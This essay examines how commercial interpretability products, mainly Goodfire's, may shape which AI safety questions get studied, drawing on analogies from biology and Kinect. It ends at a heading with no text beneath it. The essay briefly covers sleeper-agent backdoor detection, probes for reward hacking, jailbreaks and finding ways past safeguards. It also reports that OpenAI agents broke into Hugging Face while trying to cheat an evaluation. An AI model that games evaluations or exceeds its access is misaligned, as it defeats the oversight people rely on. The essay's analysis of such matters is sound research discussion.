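# How commercial interpretability tools could shape which AI safety questions get studied

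## Interpretability tools and the companies that sell them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. The field exists because engineers design the procedure by which a neural network learns, but do not write the rules it ends up following. Training leaves those rules scattered across billions of numerical parameters that nobody can simply read. Safety researchers would like to read them because testing outputs has limits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

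For most of the field's history, interpretability researchers built their own tools or borrowed a colleague's. Since late 2024, companies have sold them as services and software. These products could pull safety research toward whatever they make easy to see. Whether they do depends partly on how the tools work and at which steps someone other than the researcher has already made a choice.

### One prompt through a model

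In late 2024 Goodfire, a San Francisco interpretability company, made the model Llama 3.3 70B answer a question about the Andromeda Galaxy like a pirate. Meta releases the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download them and inspect the models' internals. Goodfire describes the demonstration in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The example is silly, but readers need no training to judge whether it worked.

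A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list to the next layer. The tool first copies these lists at one chosen layer. For Llama 3.3 70B this was layer 50, according to *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE*, a page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model internals. Goodfire's earlier version, built on the much smaller Llama 3 8B, copied them at layer 19, according to the company's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

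A single number in the list usually means little, because the concepts a person would recognise tend to lie across many of the numbers at once. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that appears to stand for one concept, such as pirate speech. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidates automatically. It is a second, smaller network that learns to split the model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. If x is the recorded list, the SAE computes

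h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list h is much longer than x and has one entry per feature. The list x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features alone. Training adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h‖₁

The left-hand term measures how much the rebuilt list differs from the original. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in h, so each active feature increases the total, and β sets the weight of this term. After training, most entries of h are zero for any given token, and the nonzero ones form a list short enough to read through.

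The features don't come with names. To label one, Goodfire collects passages that activate it, some weakly and some strongly, and asks Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they have in common. It then tests whether the label can be used to tell a passage that activates the feature from one that does not. In a harder test, a language model uses the label to pick the right passage out of four, where the other three come from features with very similar labels. Goodfire reports that many of the most influential features activate on punctuation or special formatting tokens, and that Claude tends to name the token, missing the more important information about the surrounding text that the feature holds there.

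Even a good label describes only when a feature is active. To find out what the feature does, researchers use steering, which means directly raising or lowering a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The tool sets the pirate feature to a higher value and rebuilds the list from the altered features. It then adds back the remainder, x − x̂, which the SAE did not capture, and runs the model's later layers on the result. If the label is right, the answer about Andromeda should sound like a pirate wrote it.

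Steering with the pirate feature changed the style of the model's answers but also made them less accurate. At a steering strength of 0.4, Goodfire saw a few touches of pirate speech, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, apart from the size of the galaxy. At 1.0 many were wrong, and the answer gave astronomical quantities in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false. The score was still high at 1.4 because Goodfire had asked Claude to rate the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and pirate manner, but not to check the astronomy. The experiment is decent evidence that the feature influences style. Goodfire could not identify how it damages factual recall, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed the damage.

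When researchers already know what they are looking for, they can skip the SAE and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's internal activity. The probe multiplies each number in the recorded list by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction. It needs labelled examples to learn from. Barez and colleagues recount a case involving "sleeper agents", models that somebody has trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a linear detector from pairs of prompts as plain as a question about doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The detector still separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random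 negative one, so guessing gives 50%.)

Probes are also cheap to run. Goodfire staff told Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, that a probe can cost less than having a language model judge the output, because no second large model has to run alongside the first. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for detecting reward hacking, where an AI agent earns a high score by cheating on a task.

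A probe's accuracy shows that the information is present in the model's activity, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore what the probe detects, or the probe may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the property. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to test with steering or a similar intervention.

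Probes and SAEs can influence the choice of research questions in different ways. Someone has to choose a property before training a probe, so the research question comes before the tool. An SAE supplies a ready-made catalogue of features that a researcher can browse with no question in mind. By then, whoever trained the SAE has already chosen the model, layer and text that the catalogue comes from.

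### How the tools reach researchers

The large AI laboratories build tools for their own use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) described sparse autoencoders that Anthropic had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters, so outsiders could read about the features the autoencoders found but could not repeat the work on the same model.

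Universities and individual researchers give tools away. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents 256 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of Llama-3.1-8B-Base, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. Barez and colleagues published code notebooks with their survey so that readers can reproduce key findings in the field. Users of these free tools generally have to supply their own computer and do their own programming.

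A hosted API removes both chores, because users send requests over the internet to a tool or model that runs on the vendor's computers. On 23 December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, which it called the first hosted API for this kind of interpretability. Ember covered two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and features were its "core interface". Users could search for features, steer with them, or build classifiers from them. One demonstration sorted financial news by sentiment using three features, among them "partial ownership stakes" and "business expansion", and reached 75% accuracy. Another detected attempts to bypass the model's safety training and strengthened a refusal feature in response. The early partners included the Japanese internet company Rakuten, as well as Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour.

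Renting is appealing when the model is large, because few university groups have an engineering team to spare for making the tools fast enough. Goodfire has described what it takes to record activity in a model with a trillion parameters. At a naive speed of 100 tokens per second, processing 3 billion tokens would take about a year of continuous computing. Practical work needs tens of thousands of tokens per second, and to reach that speed Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, a free program for running large models quickly. At 10,000 tokens per second, the same job takes three and a half days.

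The line between commercial and free tools is less clear than the list so far suggests. On 10 January 2025, Balsam, McGrath and colleagues released the SAEs behind Ember for anyone to download (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, 2025). Goodfire's download page directed users to Ember for the feature labels, so the free SAEs were of limited use on their own. Neuronpedia later made the 70B SAE available through its own API, with labels and steering. That copy was still online in 2026, after Goodfire had withdrawn its public SAE demo and API.

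Goodfire's current product, Silico, began as an internal tool. Goodfire introduced it in April 2026 and licenses it per user. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, its main component is an agent, an AI system that "plans and runs experiments" and returns the results. Silico also offers a health check for signs of poor training and ways to trace a model's failures to their internal causes. The product page is aimed at companies that train or fine-tune models, which have to request access. Users of Ember chose a feature and looked at it, whereas Silico users can have the agent plan the experiment as well as run it.

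Goodfire charges business customers $1,000 per seat per month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Its research contracts, in which Goodfire engineers work directly with a client, "can easily reach 7 figures", according to the same source. A $1 million contract equals the price of about 83 seats for a year. The podcast's host said Goodfire would soon introduce special prices and grants for safety researchers.

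In contract work, the client supplies the model and usually the problem. The healthcare company Prima Mente, for example, had a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that Goodfire's researchers found the model relied mainly on the fragments' length, whose diagnostic value the scientific literature had not covered. Safety work can take a similar form. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire among four outside organisations that would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. The arrangement has its own rules for scope, conflicts of interest and publication.

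Investors expect a large market. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, which included Salesforce Ventures, Lightspeed and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. OpenAI has since explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

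Goodfire is the easiest seller to study because it publishes a great deal, but other companies work in or near the same market. Fireworks AI, whose main business is running open-weight models for paying customers, has applied the Jacobian Lens to two such models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-9B. The lens reads the activity at a given layer and lists the words the model is likely to produce, before any of them appear. Anthropic's researchers invented it, and Neuronpedia now offers a version. Martian, which sells software that routes requests among language models, employs several of the Barez survey's authors. Haize Labs worked with Goodfire on using features to find ways past a model's safeguards. For these firms interpretability is one part of a different product, so any pressure they put on research may be quite different from Goodfire's.

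### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who worry about these products may be making any of three claims. The mildest is that tools influence which questions researchers study. A stronger claim is that packaging tools as commercial products changes that influence, and the strongest is that this change harms safety research. Each claim assumes the milder ones, but evidence for a milder claim is not evidence for a stronger one.

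At least one insider has described tools influencing which questions interpretability researchers study. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, an image model on which early researchers practised. They could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If that is right, it makes little sense to study neurons directly, and researchers must first train something like an SAE to separate the concepts.

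Cammarata now thinks the field misread the evidence because flaws in InceptionV1's architecture muddled the last layer and weak interpretability tools made it look worse than it was. With the same model size and training data but ordinary later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise write that the belief in unreadable neurons led much of the field toward learned features, a family of methods in which SAEs have lately lost ground. If they are right, poor tools helped steer researchers toward one family of methods for years.

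Cammarata calls this account a working hypothesis, and both works come from Goodfire, so they do not confirm each other independently. In the account, misread examples played a part as well as weak tools, and it is unclear how much each contributed. The episode supports the claim that tools influence which questions researchers study, but it is not evidence about commercial influence, because the early researchers were not using tools sold by a vendor.

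A smaller piece of evidence relates more directly to the products. When Goodfire announced its first public preview on the forum LessWrong in September 2024, one reader replied that they would love to start using it to look at jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The reader only stated an intention, and might have reached the same question with a free tool or never followed it up.

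The claim about packaging requires evidence that a sold tool directs researchers' attention differently from a free one. The design of Goodfire's preview suggests how that could happen. The company trained its SAE on a large collection of chatbot conversations because, in its words, "our use case is primarily chat-focused". It had also tried ordinary web text and broader mixtures. The mixtures produced more varied features, but more of those features were dead or very rarely active, and they seemed less suitable for steering. The finished catalogue therefore leaned toward concepts that matter in a chat product. For a Llama model of the same size, He and colleagues used the base version, before any chat training, and covered every layer, while Goodfire covered one. A researcher studying how a concept builds up from layer to layer could start with their SAEs but not with Goodfire's.

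Still, this comparison of two tools does not show what anyone did with them. Goodfire's reasons for choosing a single layer were partly technical, and an academic team short of computing power might have made the same choice. Better evidence would come from following researchers who used the same SAE, some through Ember and some through a free copy, and checking whether their questions diverged.

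Harm is even harder to establish, because it requires judging what researchers would otherwise have studied and whether that work would have been more valuable. Goodfire, for example, published its probes for reward hacking two months after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to learn how to cheat on an evaluation. If a commercial tool draws people toward a problem like that, safety research may well benefit. Showing harm would require identifying a more important question that was neglected and giving some reason to think the product caused the neglect. Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research studies concepts that humans readily understand, while concepts without a natural human description remain underexplored. They are describing the whole field, including people who have never paid for a tool, so the same gap among a vendor's customers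 would not be enough to show that the vendor caused it.

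## How a cheaper tool changes what researchers choose to study

Researchers have more questions than time, so they have to put some ahead of others. A simple model of that choice gives every question a score:

score = value × chance of success ÷ cost

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two questions. Question A has a value of 10 (the units don't matter) and a 0.3 chance of success, and would take 12 months, so its score is 10 × 0.3 ÷ 12 = 0.25. Question B has a value of 4 and a 0.5 chance of success, and would take 10 months, so its score is 0.20. The researcher starts with A. Then a company releases a tool that cuts the time needed for B to 2 months. B's score rises to 1.0, four times A's, although neither question has become more important.

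A much weaker tool would also have put B first. The two scores are equal when B takes 8 months, so saving more than two months is enough. But the saving has to be selective. If a tool cut the time for both questions to a fifth, A's score would rise to 1.25 and B's to 1.0, and the researcher would still start with A. Goodfire's single-layer SAE is selective because it saves time only on questions about that layer.

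Whether A still gets studied depends on how much time the researcher has and how many questions like B there are. With two years and only one question like B, the researcher can still finish both. The tool cuts the combined time for A and B from 22 months to 14, so doing B first delays A by two months but leaves ten months to spare, perhaps for another question like A.

Studies like A can also become a smaller share of the field's output without becoming fewer. Say ten researchers each finish one study like A per year. The tool attracts five outsiders who would never have worked on A, and each finishes six studies like B per year. The field still produces ten studies like A per year, but their share of its output falls from 100% to 25%.

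When time is fixed and questions like B are plentiful, the total amount of work on A falls. Before the tool, a researcher with a 12-month grant used the whole year for A. With the tool, the researcher can study six questions like B in that year, and finishing even one leaves too little time for A. In the model, this is a good trade because six B questions have an expected value of 12 and A has an expected value of 3. If the remaining B questions get less interesting, the researcher should return to A once their value drops below 1.

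Whether the trade is good depends on how the researcher values the results. A researcher who needs publications may value six small papers more than one important answer, and then the tool draws time away from A even if A matters more for safety. A question's share of papers can also fall even if researchers do as much work on it as before, so a falling share is weak evidence of neglect unless the number of papers fell too.

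### Receptors with a probe on the market

Biology has a good record of what researchers choose to study, because its literature databases can be used to count the papers that mention each protein. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011) reports these counts for the 48 human nuclear receptors, proteins that switch genes on or off when a hormone or similar molecule binds to them. The paper calls its counts citations, but they are numbers of papers in the PubMed database.

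They then checked which receptors had a chemical probe, a molecule that switches one protein on or off. Biologists use probes to activate or block a receptor in a living cell and watch what changes, much as researchers steer a feature in a model. The 19 most cited receptors in 2009 all had a high-quality probe that laboratories could buy, but only 2 of the other 29 did. One of those two, Rev-erbα, may have gotten its probe too late to affect the 2009 count, since a paper introducing a probe for it appeared in 2010.

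Isserlin and colleagues conclude that a molecule's quality and commercial availability mattered more than its existence. Chemists had also described molecules for many of the less cited receptors, but these worked poorly in cells, did not reach their target in the body or were not for sale. The researchers put probes that chemists had published but not released in a separate category, and no receptor with only such a probe made the top 19. Anthropic's unreleased autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet would belong in the same category.

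Biologists discovered about 30 of the receptors in this family in the mid-1990s, without knowing which natural molecules bound to them. Nothing then suggested which ones would later be studied most. Drug companies tried to make probes for all of them and succeeded for some. In the early years, most papers were about receptors with a genetic link to disease. By 2009 eight others had become major research topics, and the only thing Isserlin and colleagues could find in common among them was that good probes for them were on the market.

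The same paper gives citation figures for kinases, a family of 518 human enzymes that regulate other proteins. The 50 most popular kinases drew 84% of the family's citations up to 2002, when biologists published a catalogue of the whole family. The same 50 drew 77% between 2003 and 2008 and 74% in 2009. The 300 least studied kinases together drew 5% in 2009. Three little-studied kinases did become prominent, and geneticists had linked each one to a human disease.

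These figures are evidence of inertia more than of the effect of tools. Seven years after the catalogue listed which kinases existed, most papers were still about the ones researchers already favoured. To work on an unfamiliar kinase, researchers still had to make the purified protein, the antibodies or the probe first. An SAE's list of features is also a catalogue, so by analogy, listing thousands of features may redirect less research than making a few of them easy to test.

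Ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through cell membranes, offer a contrast to kinases. Few probes could pick out a single channel, so biologists mostly used genetic methods, which needed only a copy of a channel's DNA and could be used on almost any channel. Here researchers did tend to study the channels linked to disease. The top 10% of channels drew 50% of the citations in 2009, a much lower concentration than among kinases. This fits the model, in which researchers take up the most valuable questions first when all the questions cost about the same to study. But channels and kinases differ in many other ways, so comparing these two protein families isn't enough to confirm the model.

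### Popular proteins get tools too

Isserlin and colleagues write that they cannot separate causation from correlation, but they give three reasons for thinking that tools drive some of the research. A receptor's share of the papers on its family tended to rise around the time its probe came out. The papers introducing the first probes are among the most cited for their receptors. Of the 12 most cited papers on nuclear receptors, two introduce a probe and the other ten use one.

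A heavily cited probe paper shows that many people used or discussed the probe, but it doesn't show that the probe led them to study the receptor it targets. They may have been planning to study that receptor anyway. Even a rise in research after the probe's release could mislead if companies release probes when interest is already growing.

They have a commercial reason to do so. In Akst, *Q&A*, an interview for The Scientist, Aled Edwards, one of the receptor study's authors, considered why anyone would make a tool for a protein that nobody has studied closely. "There is no commercial value," Edwards replied, adding that the case for such a tool was circular, because scientists usually justify a project by the importance of the protein. Edwards also directed a nonprofit that promotes research on neglected proteins, so this was not a neutral observer. The costs make the point plausible all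 the same. *The era of high-quality chemical probes*, a 2022 review, gives an average of more than $2 million to develop one probe, and a vendor needs a lot of buyers to earn that back. (Programmes that make open probes for neglected proteins look to funders instead.)

So popularity may bring tools that further increase popularity. In the model, a high score today gives a vendor a reason to lower the cost, which raises the score again. The six most cited receptors of 1999 drew 71% of the family's citations that year and 72% ten years later, and each is the target of a drug on the market. A successful drug gives researchers both a tool and a medical reason to study the receptor, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed to these receptors' continued popularity.

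This objection applies less to the receptors discovered in the 1990s. Companies looked for probes across the whole group, so popularity should have had less influence on which receptors got one. Some receptors may still be easier to work with in every way, which would make them easier both to study and to find a probe for.

There is good evidence that this happens with genes in general. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) trained a statistical model to predict the number of papers on each human gene from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological traits. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the real numbers, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Fifteen traits that biologists had suspected of affecting how easy a gene is to study did almost as well, at 0.61. They include the gene's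 length and how much of its protein cells make. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) found that neglected genes tend to be less active and to be active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to investigate with standard methods. Both results support the idea that researchers favor what is easier to study. They also weaken the case that commercial tools in particular affect that choice, because an abundant protein may attract both researchers and vendors.

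*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined which genes researchers highlighted in 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. Across these studies, 18,295 genes showed a significant change, but the titles and abstracts mentioned 161 of them, mostly ones that biologists already knew well. A gene was about four times as likely to be mentioned if chemists knew of a compound that affects its activity, which resembles the receptor result on a much larger scale.

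Across four types of experiment, whether the Addgene catalogue had a plasmid for a gene predicted a mention of that gene better than any other yes-or-no factor. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that laboratories use to make cells produce a protein. Richardson and colleagues cautiously suggest that this reflects research groups making materials for the genes they already study. If so, the availability of a plasmid is partly a result of earlier research on the gene.

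### A games accessory as a natural experiment

A cleaner test needs a tool that appears for reasons unrelated to what researchers want. Microsoft accidentally provided such a test, which economists call a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, an event changes conditions for some people but not others, so economists can estimate its effect by comparing the two groups.

On 4 November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 motion sensor for its Xbox games console. Earlier cameras that could capture three-dimensional data on moving people and objects had cost $10,000 to $20,000. An electronics firm offered a prize for free software that would let other devices use the sensor, and a Spanish computer science student won it a week later. Microsoft had at first talked of working with law enforcement to keep the product tamper-resistant. Researchers could now collect three-dimensional data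 without writing the specialist code they had previously needed.

In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) traced the effect through engineering and computer science papers published from 2007 to 2014. They followed insiders, who had published on motion sensing before Kinect, and newcomers, who published on it only afterwards. They matched both groups with other researchers who had similar output, numbers of co-authors and ranges of subjects before the launch, then compared how much each group changed. To measure breadth, they used an algorithm that sorted paper abstracts into about 50 topics by the words in them.

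| Change relative to matched researchers | Insiders | Newcomers | Newcomers, leaving out motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Topics per year, counting repeats | +8% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics per year | +5% | +43% | +21% |

Research became broader. One insider applied computer-vision methods to diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours. A newcomer who had worked on sound waves began detecting seizures in infants from combined audio and video. Newcomers also wrote more papers on other subjects, so the new subject did not displace the old ones. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where the older questions make up a smaller share of research but receive no less work than before.

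The first two rows of the table rise almost exactly together, so the average paper covered about as many topics as before, and the extra breadth came from people writing more papers. Newcomers are defined as people who took up a new subject after 2010, so some of their broadening follows from the definition. Leaving out their motion-sensing papers corrects for part of this, but people who were about to expand their research anyway may also have been the most likely to pick up a Kinect. The figures for insiders avoid this problem because Furman and Teodoridis identified them by what they had published before the launch. The number of different topics insiders covered rose by 5%, or about one sixth of a topic per year.

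Kinect was also unusually cheap and heavily publicized. Furman and Teodoridis believe that automating the coding mattered more than the price, and they point out that rich universities as well as poorer institutions gained highly cited papers. They accept that they can't fully separate the effect of automation from the effects of price and publicity. An interpretability product at Goodfire's business prices might well attract fewer curious outsiders.

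These results also don't directly address the worry about safety research, because the study measures each researcher's breadth, and a field can become narrower while its researchers become broader. If a hundred people working on different subjects all add motion sensing, each of them covers more ground, but they now have a subject in common. Something like this happened among authors new to the database. About 1% of them had a motion-sensing paper in their first year in 2010, compared with 2.5% in 2014. That share is still too small to say that Kinect dominated computer science, but it does show a shift toward the tool.

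The launch of Goodfire's Ember would be a poor version of the same experiment, because Goodfire built it for people who already wanted to do interpretability. Goodfire also released the underlying SAEs for free within three weeks, so Ember's users had exclusive access to them only briefly.

### The streetlight effect

*Human genes* (Dunham, 2018) describes the streetlight effect as a bias in which people look only where searching is easiest. Anecdotes about it go back to at least the 1920s. In the usual version, someone who has lost their keys in the dark looks for them under a streetlight because they can see there.

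*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that a group can end up searching under the streetlight even when everyone in it behaves sensibly, unlike the foolish person in the story. In the paper, the light stands for information about earlier results rather than a cheap tool. The paper models several people choosing among projects with a low, medium or high payoff, which nobody knows until someone tries the project. Everyone picks a project in turn, the payoffs of the chosen projects become public, and everyone picks again. Any number of people can choose the same project and each receives the full payoff, roughly as scientists can build on the same discovery.

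The paper illustrates the problem with an example of five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. With no information, the five people try different projects. The chance that at least one project is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and in that case everyone can switch to it in the second round. On average, the group earns about 73 in total.

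Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one of the projects is worth 6. An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average, so trying one means giving up 2.4 in the first round. It also brings a 20% chance of finding a 15, which would add 9 in the second round. That chance is worth 1.8 on average, less than the 2.4 given up, so nobody explores. All five people take the 6 twice, and nobody finds a 15. The group earns 60, about 13 less than it would have without the information, even though the information is true and useful.

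The loss arises because one person gives up 2.4 to explore, while all five benefit if that person finds a 15. That chance is worth 1.8 to each of them, or 9 altogether, but the explorer has no reason to count the benefit to the other four. Only a middling result has this effect. If everyone learns that a project is worth 0, they avoid it and explore the others, and if they learn that it is worth 15, they have already found the best one.

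Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model with 180 participants in an online game in which groups of five searched for gems behind five mountains. In some rounds, the organisers showed everyone a ruby, the gem of medium value, before play began. These groups explored a share of the unknown mountains that was 39 percentage points lower than in groups that had seen nothing, and they earned about 5% less. In rounds with a diamond to find, their chance of finding it was about 56 percentage points lower. Showing a low-value topaz had no clear effect. Participants explored more than the model predicts, but seeing the ruby changed their behaviour in the direction it predicts.

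They then looked for the same pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. Their main example is Tangier disease, in which patients have very little HDL cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, and researchers concentrated on that gene. The disease comes from mutations in another gene, ABCA1, which researchers identified only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, the early leads were weak. Researchers kept trying other genes and found the right one in 1991, although the two diseases had received a similar number of papers.

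Two selected cases are weak evidence, so Hoelzemann and colleagues compared 4,760 diseases using DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. They sorted the diseases by the best gene researchers had found before 2000. Where that gene was of medium value, a later breakthrough was about 11 percentage points less likely and took 1.7 years longer than where researchers had found only weak candidates. These figures come from the paper's main results. Its abstract gives 16 percentage points and its introduction gives 2.8 years, so the smaller figures are safer to use. The database's scores also depend partly on how many sources support a link, so they reflect how much attention researchers gave the link as well as whether it is real.

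The study's closest thing to a test of tools is its comparison of human genes with and without a counterpart in mice. Many human genes have one, and scientists can study those genes more cheaply in laboratory mice, much as interpretability researchers often start with small models. Genes with a mouse counterpart first appeared in the literature 2.6 years earlier on average and were about 27% more likely to have been studied at all before 2000. The cost model predicts this, but genes that humans share with mice may also be more important on average.

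Hoelzemann and colleagues used the mouse genes to test whether early findings cause the delays. Some diseases happen to have more medium-value genes among those that are cheap to study, so researchers are more likely to find a medium-value gene first. Using this method, they estimated that an early medium-value find made a breakthrough 60 percentage points less likely. That estimate is far too large to accept as it stands. The comparison group includes diseases for which researchers had made the breakthrough before 2000, and a disease with many medium-value genes may also have fewer high-value ones to find. The result supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

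Competition weakened the effect. When only the first person to choose a mountain earned anything from it, showing the ruby no longer reduced exploration, because the others had to look elsewhere. In the gene data, breakthroughs fell by 17 percentage points for diseases with the fewest scientists. Diseases with the most scientists had no clear drop, though that estimate was imprecise. How far this applies to interpretability depends on how researchers share credit. If a second paper on a known feature earns almost as much recognition as the first, researchers have less reason to look elsewhere.

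A commercial feature catalogue could combine the two mechanisms, because it makes certain features cheap to test and its labels and demonstrations show which ones have already given interesting results. In one reading of Cammarata's history of the field, SAEs, like APOA1, were a lead rewarding enough to keep researchers from going back to the neurons. But if they believed the neurons were unreadable, that mistake could explain why they didn't go back, without any streetlight effect.

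## What paying customers want built

Kinect reached computer scientists as an accidental by-product of the games market, whereas interpretability tools reach researchers because a vendor chose to build them. A vendor that has to pay wages has a reason to start with the tasks that bring in money.

Suppose a new function needs $600,000 of engineering work. At Goodfire's price of $1,000 per seat per month, each seat brings in $12,000 a year, so 50 extra seats would cover the cost in a year. A university safety group with five seats would take ten years. A discount for safety researchers helps them use existing functions, but it weakens the financial case for building new ones for them. At half price, the same group would take twenty years to cover the cost.

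Investor funding lets a company do work that no customer has ordered. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, which equals the price of 12,500 seats for a year, so it can afford plenty of this work. Investors still expect some of it to sell eventually, so guesses about what future customers will want matter as well as what current customers want.

Some questions have no obvious buyer. A study that established whether today's interpretability methods all overlook the same kind of internal activity would benefit every AI company, including the payer's competitors, so each has a reason to let another one pay. The players in the gem game faced the same problem when one person bore the cost of exploring and all five gained from a discovery. Other questions have a buyer who may not want the answer. A company that pays for a thorough search for hidden goals in its own model may have to postpone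 a profitable release if the search finds one.

### Problems with an answer key

Goodfire has published applied work on detecting personal data, reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), finding faults in training, and the life sciences. In each case, a customer can tell whether the tool worked without knowing anything about interpretability.

Goodfire worked with Rakuten on detecting personal data. To test the detector, staff can label a few thousand messages by hand, then count how many it misses and how many it flags by mistake. A customer worried about hallucinations can compare a sample of the model's statements with reliable references. If Silico traces a failure to bad training data, the customer can correct the data, retrain the model and see whether the failure goes away. Prima Mente can test the finding about DNA fragment length on blood samples from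 new patients.

A customer may want to know whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, but nobody knows the correct answer to check an inspection against. Researchers can build practice cases, as they did with the sleeper agents, but they know about the trigger in those cases because somebody put it there. A buyer who can't tell a thorough inspection from a shallow one has little reason to pay extra for the thorough one, and a vendor who spends more on thoroughness may lose the sale to a cheaper rival.

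It is also hard for a customer to check whether a detector catches rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a customer who tests a detector on 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing a case. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore pass about 99% of such tests.

Customers may want the same things that researchers find easiest to study. Goodfire's early 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes broad traits such as helpfulness, verbosity and caution as "relatively easy to detect and shape with current tools". Owners of chat products also notice these traits and want to adjust them. If research on verbosity grows, the reason may be customer demand, or researchers may have started there because it was easy. A list of what Goodfire has built is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

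### Who invents scientific instruments

Laboratory instruments offer some evidence of how inventing a tool differs from selling it. In *The Dominant Role of Users in the Scientific Instrument Innovation Process* (1976), the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel traced 111 innovations in instruments such as the electron microscope and the gas chromatograph, which separates the chemicals in a mixture. Users had invented, prototyped and first tested about 80% of the improvements that users judged to be a significant gain in what an instrument could do. The manufacturer then made the improvement more reliable, easier to produce and more convenient, without changing its operating principle.

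Interpretability has followed a similar route so far. Anthropic's researchers had published work on SAEs before Goodfire offered SAEs as a hosted service. They also invented the Jacobian Lens, which Fireworks AI later applied to open-weight models. With Ember, Goodfire added hosting, speed and a way to search the features, which are the kinds of additions manufacturers make in von Hippel's account.

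If this continues, vendors will have limited influence over which tools get invented, but a good deal over which ones become convenient to use. Von Hippel's study offers little evidence about how manufacturers choose among inventions, because its sample includes only innovations that reached the market. It leaves out prototypes that users built and no manufacturer picked up, which are the cases of interest to someone who worries that vendors neglect important safety tools.

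Riggs and von Hippel (1994), in *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation*, studied 64 innovations in Auger and ESCA instruments, which laboratories use to analyse the surface chemistry of solid materials. Innovations of high scientific importance tended to come from users, while those of high commercial importance tended to come from manufacturers.

The incentives make this plausible. A scientist who improves an instrument can publish the results even if nobody else wants one, but a manufacturer earns nothing from the improvement until other laboratories buy it. Companies began selling ESCA instruments in the early 1970s, and industrial laboratories then wanted imaging, analysis of very small areas and higher throughput. Many academic scientists would have welcomed these too, so an improvement with a large market can still be good for science.

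The finding is a tendency in two instruments from one area of materials science. It doesn't show that manufacturers drew anyone away from scientific work, since users and manufacturers may have divided the work between them. Riggs and von Hippel also found that the importance and frequency of the innovations changed significantly over time. The market for interpretability tools is about two years old, so its current division of labour may not last.

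Goodfire also doesn't fit well into the division between users and manufacturers, because it is both. Its employees do interpretability research with the company's own tools, and Silico began as one of those tools. A Goodfire scientist who needs a new method can build it without waiting for a customer to ask. The company then decides separately whether to add the method to the product, and revenue probably affects that decision more than the decision to build the method.

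### The job a toolkit gives its user

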